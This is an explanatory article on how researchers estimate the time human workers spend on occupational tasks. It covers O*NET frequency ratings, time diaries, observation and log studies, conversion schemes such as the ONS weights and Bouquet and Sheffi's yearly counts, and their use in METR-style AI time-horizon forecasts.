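# Estimating how long human workers take to perform occupational tasks

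## What a task duration is and why forecasts need one

A task duration is the working time a person needs to carry out one piece of a job, such as drafting a contract, cleaning a patient's teeth or closing a month's accounts. Since 2025, forecasters have also used task durations to predict progress in artificial intelligence. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would take. That length has grown exponentially, and forecasters want to know when it will exceed the length of the tasks that employers pay people to do. To find out, they need durations for tasks across the whole economy. No official dataset contains these, so researchers estimate them from time diaries, surveys, frequency ratings and, increasingly, language models.

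### What O*NET records

Most research on AI and jobs starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 task statements in it. A task statement is a single line describing an activity, such as "Write fiction or nonfiction prose". Workers in each occupation rate whether each task is relevant to their job, its importance on a scale of one to five, and how often they do it, using seven categories from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task is core if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3. All other tasks are supplemental.

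None of these ratings gives the time a task takes on each occasion, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found no other public dataset that does. The ratings are also poor substitutes for durations. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing instruments as highly important, yet they presumably spend far more of the day cutting hair. A professor may spend hours on email and still rate it as unimportant. Answering a phone call and running a data analysis can have the same frequency rating because both are done daily, even though the call takes minutes and the analysis takes most of an afternoon.

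### Four quantities and one identity

People who ask how long a task takes may mean any of four quantities. Instance duration is the working time one worker needs to do the task once, without AI and excluding waits. Task frequency is how many times the task occurs in a day or a year. Time share is the fraction of an occupation's working time that goes to the task. Elapsed time is the calendar time from start to finish, including waits. For example, a lawyer might spend six hours writing a motion and receive the ruling three months later. The instance duration is six hours, and an AI system that drafted the motion in minutes would save most of that time but would not shorten the three-month wait.

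An identity connects the first three:

time share = task frequency × instance duration ÷ total working time

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use O*NET's ratings to derive how often dental hygienists perform each task. Their averages per working day include 6.01 teeth cleanings and 0.001 community health clinics, or about one clinic every thousand days. They set the working day at seven hours, which leaves an hour of the standard eight for breaks and activities O*NET doesn't list. The durations in the table below are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

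| Task | Instances per day | Assumed instance duration | Hours per day | Time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning deposits from teeth | 6.01 | 40 minutes | 4.0 | 57% |
| Running a community health clinic | 0.001 | 7 hours | 0.007 | 0.1% |

One clinic takes about ten times as long as one cleaning, but its share of the hygienist's time is several hundred times smaller. The identity also limits how long a task can take. Six cleanings fit into seven hours only if they average less than about 70 minutes each, so any survey answer or model estimate above that conflicts with the frequency rating.

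Multiplying average frequency by average duration gives the correct average time per worker only if the two are uncorrelated across workers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that faster workers may take on more instances of a task. Suppose one clerk processes ten claims a day at 20 minutes each and another processes four at 50 minutes each. Both spend 200 minutes a day on claims, but multiplying the averages, seven claims and 35 minutes, gives 245 minutes, which is more than a fifth too high. Nobody has the linked data on individual workers needed to measure this error across O*NET.

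### One statement, many durations

A task statement rarely has a single instance duration. For example, "conduct research and publish findings" is part of a university teacher's work. One instance could be an afternoon's analysis, a journal article that takes several hundred hours, or a book that takes years. Some of this spread is real variation, since the hours needed can differ greatly between two articles by the same author or between two authors writing similar articles. The rest comes from the choice of unit, because the task statement doesn't specify where one instance ends and the next begins.

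The choice of unit affects some of the four quantities more than others. An author who writes one twelve-chapter book a year, at 50 hours a chapter, has completed either one instance of 600 hours or twelve instances of 50 hours. The time share is the same either way, but the instance duration differs by a factor of twelve. That difference matters when a forecast depends on whether an AI system can yet manage tasks of that length.

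METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives a rule for deciding what counts as one task. A task should be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system is one long task, because each fix exposes problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones. Under this rule, the same O*NET statement can cover both a short task repeated many times, such as screening 500 abstracts for a literature review, and a long task, such as working out why an experiment keeps failing.

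Even with the unit settled, one number per statement can mislead. If nine of ten instances take an hour each and the tenth takes a hundred, the median is one hour, the geometric mean about 1.6 hours and the arithmetic mean 10.9 hours. An AI system that could do every instance of up to ten hours would handle 90% of the instances but only 8% of the working time. The identity for time shares requires the arithmetic mean, but METR summarizes its human times with the geometric mean.

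### The 50% time horizon

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes with 50% probability. It does not measure how long the system runs. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's human time. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and an automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure. For each AI system, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

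probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each system. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. If the ratio is five, the log-odds of success drop by about 2 for each tenfold increase in duration. A system with that slope would succeed about 88% of the time on tasks one tenth as long as its 50% horizon, and about 12% of the time on tasks ten times as long as that horizon.

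These are averages over tasks that vary a good deal in difficulty. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

On the curve, each doubling of human time also adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming the shape of the relationship in advance. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. If other kinds of work behave like software,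 the exact duration of the many office tasks that last between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't help much in predicting whether AI can do them.

Plotting each system's horizon against its release date gives the trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, with a doubling time of 207 days over the whole period. Growth has since sped up, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months, or an eightfold increase every year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's plot in November with a larger set of tasks, and growth stayed exponential on work that a program can check.

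The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. On its previous set of tasks, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later labeled all readings above 16 hours on that set unreliable, and its November update added much longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

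These horizons are also hard to compare with occupational tasks because the two may be based on different people's time. METR's testers start each task without background knowledge of the project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the code's maintainers, and that the success of AI agents fitted the contractors' times better. A worker who describes their job in a survey is more like a maintainer. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an established employee's time. The experiment is too small to justify applying that range to nursing or accountancy, but it suggests that forecasters should check whose time a duration measures before comparing it with a horizon.

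Other things besides length also make a task hard for AI. Newsroom America reports weaker results on tasks where success depends on judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, although the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Many O*NET tasks also depend on judgment and have no automatic scorer. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a forecast for a particular occupation needs a horizon suited to that occupation's work as well as a task duration.

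### Two uses of time data

Forecasts based on the time horizon need instance durations. The forecaster places each task on the horizontal axis of the success curve, shifts the curve toward longer tasks at the rate set by the doubling time, and finds the date when success becomes likely. An error in the duration therefore shifts the forecast date. If the time horizon doubles every four months, estimating 48 hours for a task that takes 12 makes the forecast date two doublings, or eight months, too late.

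Economists who want to know how much of an occupation's work language models could affect need to know how much time each task takes. In a rating scheme published in 2024 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task is exposed if a language model could substantially shorten it. The scheme gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. By this measure, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed, including planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take only 16% of a therapist's working time. For actuaries, exposed tasks make up 37% of all tasks but 89% of working time, because they are the long analytical ones. Both time figures depend on estimated durations, but the gaps are wide enough that counting tasks looks like a bad way to estimate the amount of work affected.

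A source can be good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for the other. An employee's report of spending 30% of the week on email gives a time share, but it doesn't show whether the time went to ten long messages or two hundred short ones. A reliable estimate that a novelist needs 50 hours for a chapter places the chapter on METR's curve, but it doesn't show how much of the novelist's week goes to writing and how much to revising, correspondence and publicity. Converting the categories in O*NET's frequency ratings into daily counts supplies one factor of the identity, but the duration has to come from another source.

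## Time diaries, direct observation and time records

The American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the Census Bureau has conducted for the Bureau of Labor Statistics since January 2003, records how Americans spend their days. It gives fine detail on how long they cook, clean and look after children, but it treats nearly all of a person's paid work as one activity, so it is little help in estimating how long specific job tasks take.

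### How interviewers reconstruct a day

The ATUS takes its sample from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. A household becomes eligible two months after its eighth and last CPS interview. The Census Bureau picks one member aged 15 or over at random and assigns that person a day of the week to report on. Each weekday gets 10% of the sample and each weekend day 25%, and statisticians later reweight the answers so that every day counts about equally. Someone assigned a Monday gets a call on Tuesday. If the call fails, interviewers try again on later Tuesdays for up to eight weeks. No one else in the household may answer instead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) release for 2025 is based on about 6,100 such interviews.

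According to the handbook chapter on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey*, the interviewer begins by asking, "At 4 a.m. yesterday, what were you doing?" and works forward through 24 hours. For each activity, the interviewer records what the person did, how long it lasted and, in most cases, where it happened and who else was there. Interviewers keep repeating "yesterday" so that people describe that day rather than a typical one. Two coders then independently give each activity a six-digit code, and a third person settles any disagreement. When someone did two things at once, the survey counts only the main activity, though separate questions cover childcare.

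### Why a working day appears as one block

Interviewers have twelve shortcut keys for common activities. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Questionnaire* (2021), the fourth is "Working at main job". Once the interviewer presses it, the diary holds a start time and a stop time but nothing about what the person worked on. A sample diary in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025) shows the result for a commuter:

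| Reported activity | Place | Coded as |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the train station | Car | Travel related to work |
| Waiting in the car | Train station | Travel related to work |
| Riding train to work | Train | Travel related to work |
| Walking to office | On foot | Travel related to work |
| Waiting in line at security | Workplace | Security procedures related to work |
| Being searched at security | Workplace | Security procedures related to work |
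| Working | Workplace | Work, main job |

This person's diary has six entries for the time before they reach their desk and one for everything they do there. Another sample diary lists thirteen activities for a business traveler, including packing, checking out of a hotel and waiting in line at an airport. Again, only one entry is "Working". According to the rules' passage on high school students, interviewers should treat the school day like the working day and not collect the individual activities within it.

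More detailed answers from respondents wouldn't solve the problem, because the survey gives many different job tasks the same code. If a teacher says she graded papers from eight until ten in the evening, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS 2025 Lexicon* codes this as "Work, main job", along with writing memos, reading e-mail, calling clients, attending sales training and designing a website. Housework, by contrast, has separate codes for laundry, interior cleaning and mending clothes. The codes differ in detail because the Bureau developed the survey to measure unpaid work such as childcare and housework, and already had other surveys for the hours people spend in paid jobs.

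Work entries don't measure how long a task takes either. If an accountant works from 8:30 to 12:15, has lunch, and works again from 1:00 to 5:30, the diary contains work entries of 3 hours 45 minutes and 4 hours 30 minutes, which are only the times worked before and after lunch. If the accountant eats alone and describes the meal as part of the job, coders count lunch as work too, so all nine hours carry the same code. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore judged the ATUS too coarse for timing individual tasks.

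### What the diaries can supply

The ATUS does measure total hours, and it shows when and where people work. These are the 2025 figures for five of its ten occupation groups, counting main jobs only and leaving out the commute:

| Occupation group | Average hours on days worked | Share who did some work at home | Average hours at home, for those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | 7.4 | 57.0% | 5.6 |
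| Professional | 7.5 | 44.5% | 4.8 |
| Office and administrative support | 7.9 | 28.6% | 6.0 |
| Service | 7.3 | 11.5% | 3.7 |
| Production | 8.3 | 12.9% | 4.6 |

Average working time across the ten groups ranges from 7.3 hours in service jobs to 8.6 hours in installation and repair, a difference of 18%. Total working time, the denominator in the identity for time shares, therefore varies little between broad groups. Instance durations can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred within a single job, so they must account for most of the uncertainty in a time share.

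One year of diaries is too few to study detailed occupations. About half the interviews concern weekend days, when most people are off. At the 2025 rates, roughly 2,000 of the 6,100 diaries would contain any paid work, or about two for each occupation in O*NET. Researchers therefore pool years. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, combined diaries from 2004 to 2023 for about 124,000 people outside the technology sector. They rated each occupation's exposure to AI by how closely its task descriptions matched the text of AI patents. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week over the whole period. For exposure to generative AI, the same difference was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours after ChatGPT's release. Because the diaries measure total hours, they can't show which tasks filled the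 extra time, or whether each task became shorter while people took on more of them.

Total working hours also limit how long a task can take. For example, all of a hygienist's cleanings in a day must fit within a seven-hour workday. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues include a daily time budget of this kind in a linear program. The limit is useful for frequent tasks, but for a task that someone does once a year, it is a whole year's work, so it hardly constrains the long, rare tasks that AI systems are likely to manage last.

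### Diary hours and remembered hours

Most labor statistics rely on people's memory of a week, not on diaries. The CPS covers about 60,000 households a month and includes questions about both the hours people usually work and the hours they actually worked in one particular week, normally the one containing the 12th of the month. Diaries should be more accurate, since people need to remember only one day and the entries must add up to 24 hours. Because everyone in the ATUS comes from a CPS household, researchers can compare the two for the same people. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, did so for workers aged 18 to 64, using data from 2003 to 2007:

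| Question | Remembered hours per week | Diary hours per week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hours, asked in the ATUS | 41.2 | 37.5 | +3.7 |
| Usual hours, asked in the CPS | 40.4 | 38.4 | +2.0 |
| Actual hours last week, asked in the CPS | 39.7 | 39.5 | +0.2 |
| Actual hours, against diaries from CPS reference weeks only | 39.7 | 40.7 | −0.9 |

Answers about "usual" hours are as much as 10% too high, while answers about "actual" hours are close to the diaries. The last row is the fairest test of memory because both figures refer to the same part of the month. In that row, people slightly understated their hours. The CPS reference week is atypical, partly because officials chose it to avoid holidays. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts actual hours in that week about 5% above diary hours in the rest of the month, so multiplying a CPS week by 52 overstates a year's work.

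An earlier analysis by Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) reported overestimates of about three hours for all three questions. Frazis and Stewart checked it by calculating the share of men implied by its averages for men, women and everyone. One column gave a share of minus 14%, which must have come from a programming or transcription error.

They also disputed the claim that people who work the longest hours exaggerate the most. The gap between reported hours and diary hours does grow with reported hours. But people who exaggerate are more likely to end up in the group reporting 60 hours, so the gap would grow even if exaggeration were unrelated to true hours. The same would happen in a chart plotting errors in estimates of task duration against the estimates themselves.

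An accurate average can hide errors that cancel out. *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours*, a review by economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that college graduates and full-time workers tend to overstate their hours, while high school graduates and part-time workers understate theirs. About 5 to 6% of workers in the CPS report more than one job, compared with 10 to 11% in the ATUS. Second jobs average about 14 hours a week in the CPS and about 9 in the ATUS. The CPS therefore counts too few second jobs but too many hours for each, which makes the total nearly right. That is accurate enough for measuring the workweek, but not for estimating how work time is divided, which requires each part to be accurate too.

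### Observing and logging individual tasks

In a time-and-motion study, an observer follows a worker and records when each task starts and stops. For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues, 2016), observers followed 57 American physicians in four specialties for 430 hours. During the office day, the physicians spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on electronic health records and desk work. The observers didn't cover evenings, but 21 of the physicians kept diaries of them and reported another one to two hours of work a night, mostly on the records.

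Work sampling costs less than continuous observation. The researcher checks what a worker is doing at random moments, and the fraction of checks in which the worker is doing a given task estimates the fraction of time spent on it. *A 36-Hospital Time and Motion Study* (Hendrich, Chow and colleagues, 2008) used handheld devices to prompt nurses at random times. Documentation took 35% of the time they spent on nursing practice, and giving medication took 17%.

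With n independent checks, the standard error of an estimated time share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). Estimating a 5% share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 checks. Converting the share into a duration per task also requires a count of how many times the task was done.

Software can record time automatically. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017) used the event logs of an electronic health record system to measure the work of 142 family physicians in Wisconsin. The physicians averaged 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour working day in the system, including 1.4 hours after clinic hours. This 52% share is close to the 49% that Sinsky and colleagues' observers recorded, although the two studies defined the working day and desk work differently.

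*Physician Time Spent Using the Electronic Health Record During Outpatient Encounters* (Overhage and McCallie, 2020) reports time per visit from logs of about 100 million patient visits. Physicians spent an average of 16 minutes 14 seconds per visit using the health record, 24% of it on documentation. If writing one visit's notes counts as one task instance, the task takes about four minutes. Forecasts based on time horizons need task durations like this, but few occupations have comparable data.

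Directly observing each of O*NET's 1,016 occupations for 430 hours would take about 437,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work, not counting the time to analyze the notes. Even then, rare tasks would hardly appear. An observer would expect to wait a thousand working days to see a dental hygienist run a community health clinic. Logs avoid this problem, but they exist only for work done through software that records people's actions, and employers or software vendors usually control them. They also omit whatever happens off the screen. Analysts can't tell from a log whether a physician is thinking about a diagnosis or has left the room, so they have to choose how long a pause may last before they stop counting it as work.

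Observation can also change the work. Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, interviewed patients whom clinicians in Tanzania saw before or after a research team arrived. The quality of care that patients described rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, then gradually returned to about its old level between the tenth and fifteenth consultations. The study didn't measure time, but a more thorough consultation probably takes longer, so the first hours of an observation are the least reliable. Factory workers whose piece rates depend on a time study also have a reason to slow down while the observer is present.

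People who log their own hours introduce different errors. Many lawyers bill in units of six minutes, so a two-minute call can be recorded as six. A lawyer with an annual target for billable hours has a reason to round up, and one working for a fixed fee has little reason to record time carefully. Anyone who fills in a timesheet on Friday is relying on memory again. Software developers' tickets each describe a single piece of work, which makes the unit clear, and Anthropic has used tickets with tracked times to test its Claude models' estimates. The tracked hours are essential because a ticket that stays open from Monday to Friday may have needed only an hour's work.

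The sources therefore measure different parts of the identity, and the two large government surveys measure only its denominator:

| Source | Instance duration | Task frequency | Time share | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATUS and CPS | No | No | No, only total working time | No |
| Time-and-motion study | Yes, if observers mark each instance | Yes, for common tasks | Yes | Rarely |
| Work sampling | Only with a separate count of instances | No | Yes | No |
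| Software logs | Yes, for work on screen | Yes | Only with total hours from another source | Yes, from time stamps |
| Billing records and tickets | Yes, if each covers one instance and includes hours | Yes, for recorded work | Yes, if workers log all their time | Yes, from opening and closing dates |

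## Turning O*NET frequency ratings into shares of working time

Direct observation and software logs measure task times closely, but only in a few occupations. O*NET's frequency ratings are much cruder but cover most of the US economy, so researchers have tried to convert them into shares of working time. Because the ratings don't include durations, every conversion involves an assumption about how long tasks take.

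### What the survey asks

In O*NET's questionnaire, workers say whether each task is part of their job and, if it is, choose one of the seven frequency categories in O*NET's *Task Categories* file. For some occupations, experts answer as well as or instead of workers. O*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives the results for 911 occupations, including the percentage of people who chose each frequency category, with sample sizes and standard errors.

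The categories are wide. "More than monthly" could mean 13 times a year or 50. "Hourly or more" has no upper limit, so a cashier who scans a thousand items a day and a nurse who checks a monitor every hour would give the same answer. Some activities have no natural count. The conversion by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues produces an estimate of 5.26 times a day for airline pilots monitoring their instruments, although pilots do so continuously during a flight.

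Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list ten earlier schemes for weighting the tasks in an occupation. Five are meant to measure time, and four of those start from O*NET's frequency categories. One of the four multiplies frequency by importance, which improves the time estimate only if important tasks take longer. The other three differ mainly in the number they assign to each category.

### Fitting a coefficient to each category

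Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, started from published estimates of the probability that computers will automate each job. They wanted to divide each job's probability among its tasks, so they needed to know how much of the job each task makes up. They defined a task's share as a weighted average of the survey answers:

time share = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + x₇f₇

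Here f₁ to f₇ are the fractions of respondents who chose each category, and x₁ to x₇ are coefficients for that job. If x₇ is 0.1, a task that everyone does hourly takes up 10% of the job.

The coefficients must never fall as frequency rises, and the shares within a job must add up to one. Many sets of coefficients meet these conditions, so Brandes and Wattenhofer used a linear program, a method for minimizing a sum under linear constraints, to make the coefficients of related jobs as similar as possible. Across 735 jobs, the coefficients of related jobs differed by 0.000145 on average, while the average coefficient was 0.060.

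That small difference shows that the program did what they asked of it, but no measured time went into it. The results for judges look doubtful:

| Task | Share of a judge's time |
|---|---|
| Reading documents on pleadings and motions | 10.1% |
| Supervising other judges and court staff | 8.5% |
| Researching legal issues and writing opinions | 6.5% |
| Writing decisions on cases | 5.1% |
| Performing wedding ceremonies | 2.7% |

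The method gives researching and writing opinions only 2.4 times as much working time as performing weddings, although an opinion can take days and a ceremony rarely takes an hour. Because the coefficients can't fall as frequency rises, a task that everyone does yearly can never get a larger share than one that everyone does daily, however long the yearly task takes. The method also doesn't use the first survey question. The frequency fractions add up to 100% among people who do the task, so a task that only a tenth of judges perform counts as much as one that all judges perform, if those who do each task do it equally often.

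### Time weights for green tasks

Josh Martin and Ellys Monahan of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) dealt with both problems in *Developing a Method for Measuring Time Spent on Green Tasks* (2022). They wanted to measure the working time spent on activities such as saving energy, recycling and cutting pollution. The UK has no equivalent of O*NET, so they applied the American task data to British jobs.

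They began by adding an eighth category, "never", for workers who say a task isn't part of their job. In their example, 80% of workers call a task relevant, and 10% of those do it hourly or more. So 20% of all workers never do the task, and 8% do it hourly or more.

Martin and Monahan then gave each category a time weight, the fraction of working time they expected a task of that frequency to take. The weights run from 0.02 for "yearly or less" to 0.16 for "hourly or more". A task done every hour may take only five minutes each time, or about 8% of the day, while a yearly task may be an annual report taking several days. To help set the weights, they looked at the tasks that workers most often put in each category and used regression analysis, but they still call the weights "fairly arbitrary".

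Multiplying the weights by the percentages of workers gives the example task a score of 7.32. If the occupation's other two tasks score 8.13 and 1.05, dividing each score by the total gives time shares of 44.4%, 49.3% and 6.4%.

With this method, the Office for National Statistics estimated that green tasks took up 7 to 8% of hours worked in the UK in 2019, compared with 5 to 6% between 1997 and 2007. Since the same weights apply in every year, errors in them probably affect the level more than the trend. The trend is also uncertain because O*NET updates only about 100 occupations a year. Most occupations had two or three sets of ratings between 2003 and 2021, so Martin and Monahan filled in the years between ratings with straight lines.

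### Counting occurrences per year

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, instead converted each category into a number of occurrences per year and assumed that every occurrence takes the same amount of time. Their calculation has four steps.

First comes a probability for each answer. If R is the fraction of workers who call a task relevant, and F₁ to F₇ are the fractions of those workers who chose each frequency category, then

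p₀ = 1 − R, and pᵣ = R × Fᵣ for r = 1 to 7

These eight probabilities add up to one, with p₀ standing for "never". Each category then receives a yearly count:

w = (0, 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780, 2,080)

The counts assume a year of 52 five-day weeks with eight hours of work a day. "Daily" becomes 260 occurrences, "several times daily" becomes three a day, and "hourly or more" becomes one for each of the year's 2,080 working hours. The expected number of occurrences of task k is

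μₖ = w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ + … + w₇p₇

Dividing by the total for all tasks in the occupation gives the task's share:

share of task k = μₖ ÷ (sum of μ over all the occupation's tasks)

The counts involve some guesswork. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count "several times daily" as two occurrences a day and "hourly or more" as seven, while Bouquet and Sheffi use three and eight. For rarer tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adjust the counts to the hours and weeks that people in each occupation work.

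Bouquet and Sheffi cite the ONS method as a precedent for assuming equal durations, but the ONS weights imply very unequal ones. Multiplying an ONS weight by 2,080 hours gives the hours per year that a task in that category would take, and dividing by Bouquet and Sheffi's count gives the hours per instance:

| Frequency category | ONS time weight | Bouquet and Sheffi's yearly count | Instance duration that the two imply |
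|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 0.02 | 1 | 42 hours |
| More than yearly | 0.03 | 4 | 16 hours |
| More than monthly | 0.06 | 24 | 5.2 hours |
| More than weekly | 0.08 | 104 | 1.6 hours |
| Daily | 0.10 | 260 | 48 minutes |
| Several times daily | 0.13 | 780 | 21 minutes |
| Hourly or more | 0.16 | 2,080 | 10 minutes |

The final division by the occupation's total changes all these durations by the same factor, so in every occupation the ONS weights treat an instance of a yearly task as 260 times as long as an instance of an hourly one. An hourly task therefore gets eight times the time share of a yearly task under the ONS weights, compared with 2,080 times under Bouquet and Sheffi's counts.

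Large counts also give a few respondents a lot of influence. Under Bouquet and Sheffi's counts, workers do the ONS example task an average of 341 times a year. The 8% who chose "hourly or more" account for 49% of those occurrences, compared with 17% of the score under the ONS weights. If the survey had 25 respondents and one changed their answer from "daily" to "hourly or more", the average count would rise by 21% and the ONS score by 3%.

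### What the counts imply about jobs

Bouquet and Sheffi illustrate their method with farm labor contractors, who recruit and manage crews of farm workers:

| Task | Occurrences per year | Share | Standard error of share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising contracted employees | 471 | 24.1% | 5.4 |
| Employing foremen to deal with workers | 354 | 18.1% | 6.3 |
| Paying wages | 343 | 17.5% | 7.3 |
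| Providing food, water and field sanitation | 287 | 14.6% | 3.0 |
| Recruiting and hiring workers | 246 | 12.6% | 4.4 |
| Furnishing tools | 142 | 7.3% | 1.7 |
| Directing and transporting workers to sites | 116 | 5.9% | 1.5 |

The seven counts add up to 1,960. If every instance took the same amount of time and together they filled a 2,080-hour year, each would take about 64 minutes, whether the contractor was handing out tools or hiring a crew. The count for paying wages is also odd, since it is more than once per working day.

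The standard errors reflect only the survey's sample size. They were difficult to calculate because O*NET gives an error for each frequency category but doesn't show how the errors are related. The eight probabilities must add up to one, so an overestimate in one category requires an underestimate in another. For each task, Bouquet and Sheffi chose the covariance matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries that fits the known errors and this constraint. Even with no uncertainty about durations, the 95% confidence interval for paying wages runs from about 3% to 32%.

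Bouquet and Sheffi started with 12,495 tasks that had enough data and dropped 720, mostly because the estimated variances were at the edge of what was mathematically possible. That left 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations. They merged these occupations into 290 broader Census occupations to combine the shares with employment and pay data. On average, the most frequent task in a Census occupation accounts for 12% of implied labor input, the top three for 31% and the top five for 46%. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so an even split would give the top three about 16%.

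Bouquet and Sheffi conclude that most jobs have a small core of dominant tasks. The data do show that a few tasks account for a large part of all occurrences. If rare tasks take somewhat longer than common ones, working time is spread more evenly across tasks than occurrences are. If they take much longer, the tasks that take up the most time may not be the most frequent ones.

### Testing the yearly counts

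To test how much their choice of counts matters, Bouquet and Sheffi recalculated the shares of 9,821 tasks using two other sets of counts. The "aggressive" counts are based on work 365 days a year and rise to 2,920 for hourly tasks. The "compressed" counts range from 1 to 100. They report an R² of 0.966 between the baseline and compressed shares, and 0.670 between the baseline and aggressive shares. R² is the fraction of the variation in one set of shares that the other can account for, so 1 would be perfect agreement.

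These results don't fit the counts in the paper. From "daily" upward, every aggressive count is 1.4 times the baseline count, and dividing by the occupation's total removes any common factor. In an occupation with one daily task and one hourly task, the hourly task's share is 89% under both the baseline and aggressive counts, but 80% under the compressed counts. The aggressive shares should therefore be nearly the same as the baseline shares, and the compressed shares should differ more.

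The most likely explanation is that the paper swaps the labels of the two alternatives. The aggressive shares would then nearly match the baseline, which would also explain why the R² between the compressed and aggressive shares, 0.688, is close to 0.670. Compressing the counts would lower R² to about 0.67, but the rank correlation would still be about 0.91, so the counts would affect the order of the tasks much less than they affect the sizes of the shares.

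### When instances differ in length

Equal durations are a much stronger assumption than any particular set of counts. Suppose a worker does a 5-minute task 780 times a year and a 16-hour task 24 times a year:

| | 5-minute task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences per year | 780 | 24 |
| Hours per year | 65 | 384 |
| Share with equal durations | 97% | 3% |
| Share with ONS weights | 68% | 32% |
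| Share with actual durations | 14% | 86% |

The short task takes about a seventh of the working time, but frequency alone gives it almost all of it. The ONS weights reduce the short task's share but still make it the largest.

The size of the error follows from the identity for time shares:

true share = frequency share × (duration of the task ÷ average duration of all instances)

In this example, the 804 instances average 33.5 minutes. The rare, long task lasts 28.6 times the average, so its share rises from 3% of instances to 86% of working time. The common, short task lasts 0.15 times the average, so its share falls from 97% to 14%. The common task happens 32.5 times as often as the rare one, so the rare task takes up more total time only if each instance lasts more than 32.5 times as long.

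Bouquet and Sheffi recognize that their method may give too little weight to long, infrequent "deep work". To test this, they had a language model classify tasks as routine or non-routine, then counted each instance of a non-routine task as longer. When they assumed non-routine instances lasted twice as long, the R² between the original and adjusted shares was 0.86. It was above 0.71 at three times the length and 0.56 at five times.

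This test is easier to pass than it looks. Every non-routine task gets the same multiplier, so answering an unusual question and writing a yearly plan are still assumed to take equally long. In an occupation with only non-routine tasks, the multiplier cancels out and the shares don't change. Both sets of shares also use the same frequencies. In addition, the comparison pools occupations with different numbers of tasks. The average share is about 14% in an occupation with seven tasks and 3% in one with thirty, however the time is divided, and this difference raises R² even if the two sets disagree within each occupation.

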